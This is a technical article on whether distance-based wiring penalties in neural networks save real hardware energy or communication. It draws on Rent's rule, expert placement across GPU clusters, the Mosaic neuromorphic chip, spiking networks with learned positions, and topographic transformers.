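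The energy a computer uses to fetch a weight depends on where the weight is stored, not on the positions of the units it connects. The weights of "short" and "long" connections are stored in the same memory and take similar routes to the arithmetic circuits. Removing weights can therefore save energy if the software no longer has to fetch them, but replacing a long connection with an equally strong short one does not save energy.

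A unit's position can matter on a chip that keeps different units in different places. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent data across a Cerebras chip, which takes up a whole silicon wafer, and found that the number of clock cycles the transfer took depended on the distance. They also report that moving a byte 161 millimetres used 34,454 times less energy on the wafer than on a system of H100 GPUs. That ratio is doubtful because their printed formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them.

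### Rent's rule in brains and circuits

Chip designers also try to keep wires short, and their circuits tend to follow a pattern called Rent's rule. For a block of a circuit that contains n elements, the number of connections that cross the block's border is roughly:

c = k nᵖ

Here k is a constant and p, the Rent exponent, lies between 0 and 1. If k is 3 and p is 0.75, a block of 16 elements has 24 external connections and a block of 256 has 192. The larger block has 16 times as many elements but only eight times as many external connections, because a larger share of its connections stay inside the block.

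In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) tested Rent's rule on a small benchmark chip circuit, the nervous system of *C. elegans* and the human brain. They first ignored the nodes' positions and repeatedly divided each network in half, cutting as few connections as possible. They then placed 5,000 boxes of random sizes over the physical layout and counted the connections that crossed each box's border. Each method gives an exponent that describes how the number of crossing connections grows with the number of nodes inside a part or box. In an efficient layout of these networks, the two exponents should be nearly equal.

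| Network | Nodes | Exponent without positions | Exponent in physical space | Average connection length, relative to random rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip circuit | 440 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 71% |
| *C. elegans* | 277 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 60% |
| Human brain (five people) | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 42% |

All three networks also contained modules within modules, and none used as little wire as possible. When the team reconnected the nodes to minimise wire, the average length fell by more than half, but the exponent calculated without node positions dropped to between 0.43 and 0.57. Bassett and colleagues conclude that brains and circuits both use extra wire because it allows a more complex pattern of connections.

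The physical layouts are less similar. The chip circuit's physical exponent of 0.90 is well above its ideal value and close to the 0.93 of its randomly rewired version, so by this measure the two nervous systems have more efficient layouts. However, one small circuit is weak evidence about chips in general, and the human data describe brain regions, not neurons. *The fractal brain* lists as an open question whether Rent's rule holds for the mammalian neocortex.

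Rent's rule describes the wires that a manufacturer builds into a chip. Every network that runs on the chip uses the same wires, so training a more modular network does not remove any of them.

### Traffic between experts

Distance affects large models more directly when their parts are on different machines. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If the chosen experts are on other GPUs, the token's activations have to travel there and the results back.

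*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model whose designers took into account the slower links between machines. Each machine has eight GPUs. In practice, data move between GPUs in the same machine at about 160 gigabytes per second, but between machines at only about 40. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the router sends a token to eight of 256 experts, and the token also goes to one expert that every token uses.

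If a token's eight experts were in eight different machines, the token would cross the slow network eight times. The designers therefore put 32 experts in each of eight machines and let the router choose experts from at most four machines per token. A token crosses the slow network once for each machine, and fast links inside the machine carry it to the right GPUs. The limit cuts the maximum number of slow transfers from eight to four.

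Zhao and colleagues also calculated that, in an idealised system with one expert per device, network links of 50 gigabytes per second would limit the model to 67 tokens per second for each user. Links of 900 gigabytes per second would raise the limit to about 1,200.

Placing experts well can also reduce traffic. *Mozart* (2026) puts experts that are often active together on the same device, so each token needs fewer copies. BIMT's swaps also bring strongly connected units together, but in *Mozart* the shorter distance saves real communication. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) reports about 15% faster training after matching traffic to the cluster's physical layout.

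In the system that *MoRE* (2026) describes, the router, rather than communication, took up most of the layer's time, and a router that needed less computation made the layer up to 3.1 times as fast.

A penalty for each additional machine that a token visits could save time on a cluster. However, it would distinguish only a few distances, such as the same GPU, the same machine or another machine. It would also group whole experts, each with millions of weights, without arranging the units inside them.

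### A chip with cheaper local connections

At a much smaller scale, short connections in neuromorphic hardware can use less energy than long ones. *Mosaic* (Dalgaty, Moro and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip designed as a grid of tiles. Some tiles contain a few densely connected artificial neurons, and others act as routers that either pass a spike on or block it. The team estimates that a spike uses 0.4 picojoules inside its own tile and 1.6 to reach the next one.

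The design also has a counterpart to wire volume, which is the number of memory devices. A conventional grid reserves a device for every possible connection, including those the network never uses. Mosaic needs almost ten times fewer devices for a network of 1,024 neurons with four per tile, but it saves none for a network of 128 neurons.

Dalgaty and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that favoured connections within a tile or between nearby tiles. About 95% of spikes then stayed in their own tile and about 4% went to the next one. If the remaining 1% travelled three tiles, sending a spike would use about 0.49 picojoules on average, less than a third of the energy needed if every spike went to a neighbouring tile.

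The restricted connections lowered median accuracy by about 3 percentage points for detecting abnormal heartbeats and 2.5 for recognising spoken digits, but had little effect on a simulated running task. Imprecise hardware weights lowered accuracy by another one or two points on the first two tasks.

The comparison with other chips is less certain. The team built and measured the circuits for individual tiles but simulated the complete networks. For the heartbeat task, they estimated that Mosaic would use 0.81 nanowatts to route spikes, compared with 7.71 for Intel's Loihi chip. This estimate assumes pulses of 10 nanoseconds, but the team found in its own simulations that pulses needed to last about 100 nanoseconds to be reliable. If energy rises in proportion to pulse length, Mosaic loses its advantage over Loihi on this task. It would keep some advantage on the spoken digits, where the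 estimated gap was about fiftyfold.

Keeping connections short matters less on other neuromorphic chips. In the team's table, Loihi uses 23.6 picojoules to process a spike within one core and 3.5 picojoules to send it to the next core. Reducing the number of spikes would therefore save more energy on Loihi than shortening their routes.

### When distance sets the timing

Distance can also become part of the computation, without any saving in hardware. In November 2025, Mészáros and colleagues introduced the spiking networks in which training moves the units and each signal's delay depends on how far it travels. A spike sent at time t arrives at t + dᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two units:

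dᵢⱼ = √((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²)

Suppose unit A fires at time 0 and unit B at time 5. A third unit, C, is 8 away from A and 3 away from B, so both spikes reach it at time 8. Together they may be enough to make C fire, in which case C detects that B fired five steps after A. If C moved to a point 3 away from A and 8 away from B, the spikes would arrive at times 3 and 13, and C would probably miss the pattern. Moving a unit changes what this network computes, even if every weight stays the same.

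Training calculates how a small change in each delay would affect the error and moves the units accordingly. Moving one unit changes its delays to and from every other unit, so the network has far fewer numbers to learn than if it learned each delay separately. With 128 units on a plane, it learns 256 coordinates instead of 16,384 delays.

Networks with learned positions recognised spoken digits about as accurately as networks that learned every delay separately. But networks with no positions, and one delay for each sending unit, did at least as well. The experiment shows that a network can use distance, but not that it needs positions to perform well. The networks were small and learned only one task. According to the team, delays become less useful as a network gains units, because it can store information about the past in other ways.

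Learned positions encouraged the networks to rely on short connections. When the team removed the longest 5 to 30% of connections from networks trained without any penalty, accuracy fell less in those with learned positions than in those with separate delays. Removing random or weak connections affected both kinds similarly. Relying on short connections could help on digital neuromorphic chips, which hold delayed spikes in memory buffers that are resource-intensive and limited in size. On a GPU, the program only simulates the delay, so a shorter distance saves no wire.

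### Why transformers are hard to lay out in space

In a simple network, each weight joins two units, so the connection's length is the distance between them. Most weights in a transformer connect a unit to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each number in the list is a channel. A neuron in the second layer can influence one in the tenth by writing to a channel that the later neuron reads, even though no weight joins them directly.

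Researchers could give each residual stream channel a position, but that position would have to be the same in every layer. Suppose a neuron at position 0 writes to a channel at position 5, and a neuron at position 10 reads from it. With weights of 1, the distance penalty is 5 + 5 = 10, whether the second neuron is one layer later or 20, because the residual stream carries the signal forward without any weights. The penalty therefore counts distance within a layer but not between layers, whereas fibres in a brain have to cover the whole route.

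When units have the same positions in every layer, training can easily reduce a spatial loss without organising each layer separately. When Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM shared positions, the model passed the same spatial pattern from layer to layer. They avoided this by randomising the positions separately for each layer and measuring activity before it entered the residual stream. As a result, units at the same position in neighbouring layers have no special relationship, so a module that spans several layers has no single location.

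*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model that converts the activity after each layer to a two-dimensional sheet and then back to the form that the next layer needs. All the information has to pass through the sheet, so researchers can disable a patch of it and see what the model can no longer do. The conversions change the activity very little at first, so the method can start from a trained model. Converting after every layer slightly increases the computation needed to run the model.

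### What a spatial penalty has to offer

To save physical resources, a distance penalty should use distances taken from the hardware. On Mosaic, the relevant distance is the number of tiles a spike crosses, and on a cluster it is whether a token has to leave its machine. On a single GPU, penalizing whole blocks of weights would be more useful than penalizing connection length. Coordinates from a human cortex match none of these layouts, so a network whose wiring is short in those coordinates may still be inefficient on a chip.

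Most experiments with distance penalties used networks small enough to fit on one GPU, where the penalty saves no wire and adds computation during training. On such hardware, a distance penalty is worth using only if it improves the network's performance or makes the network easier to interpret.
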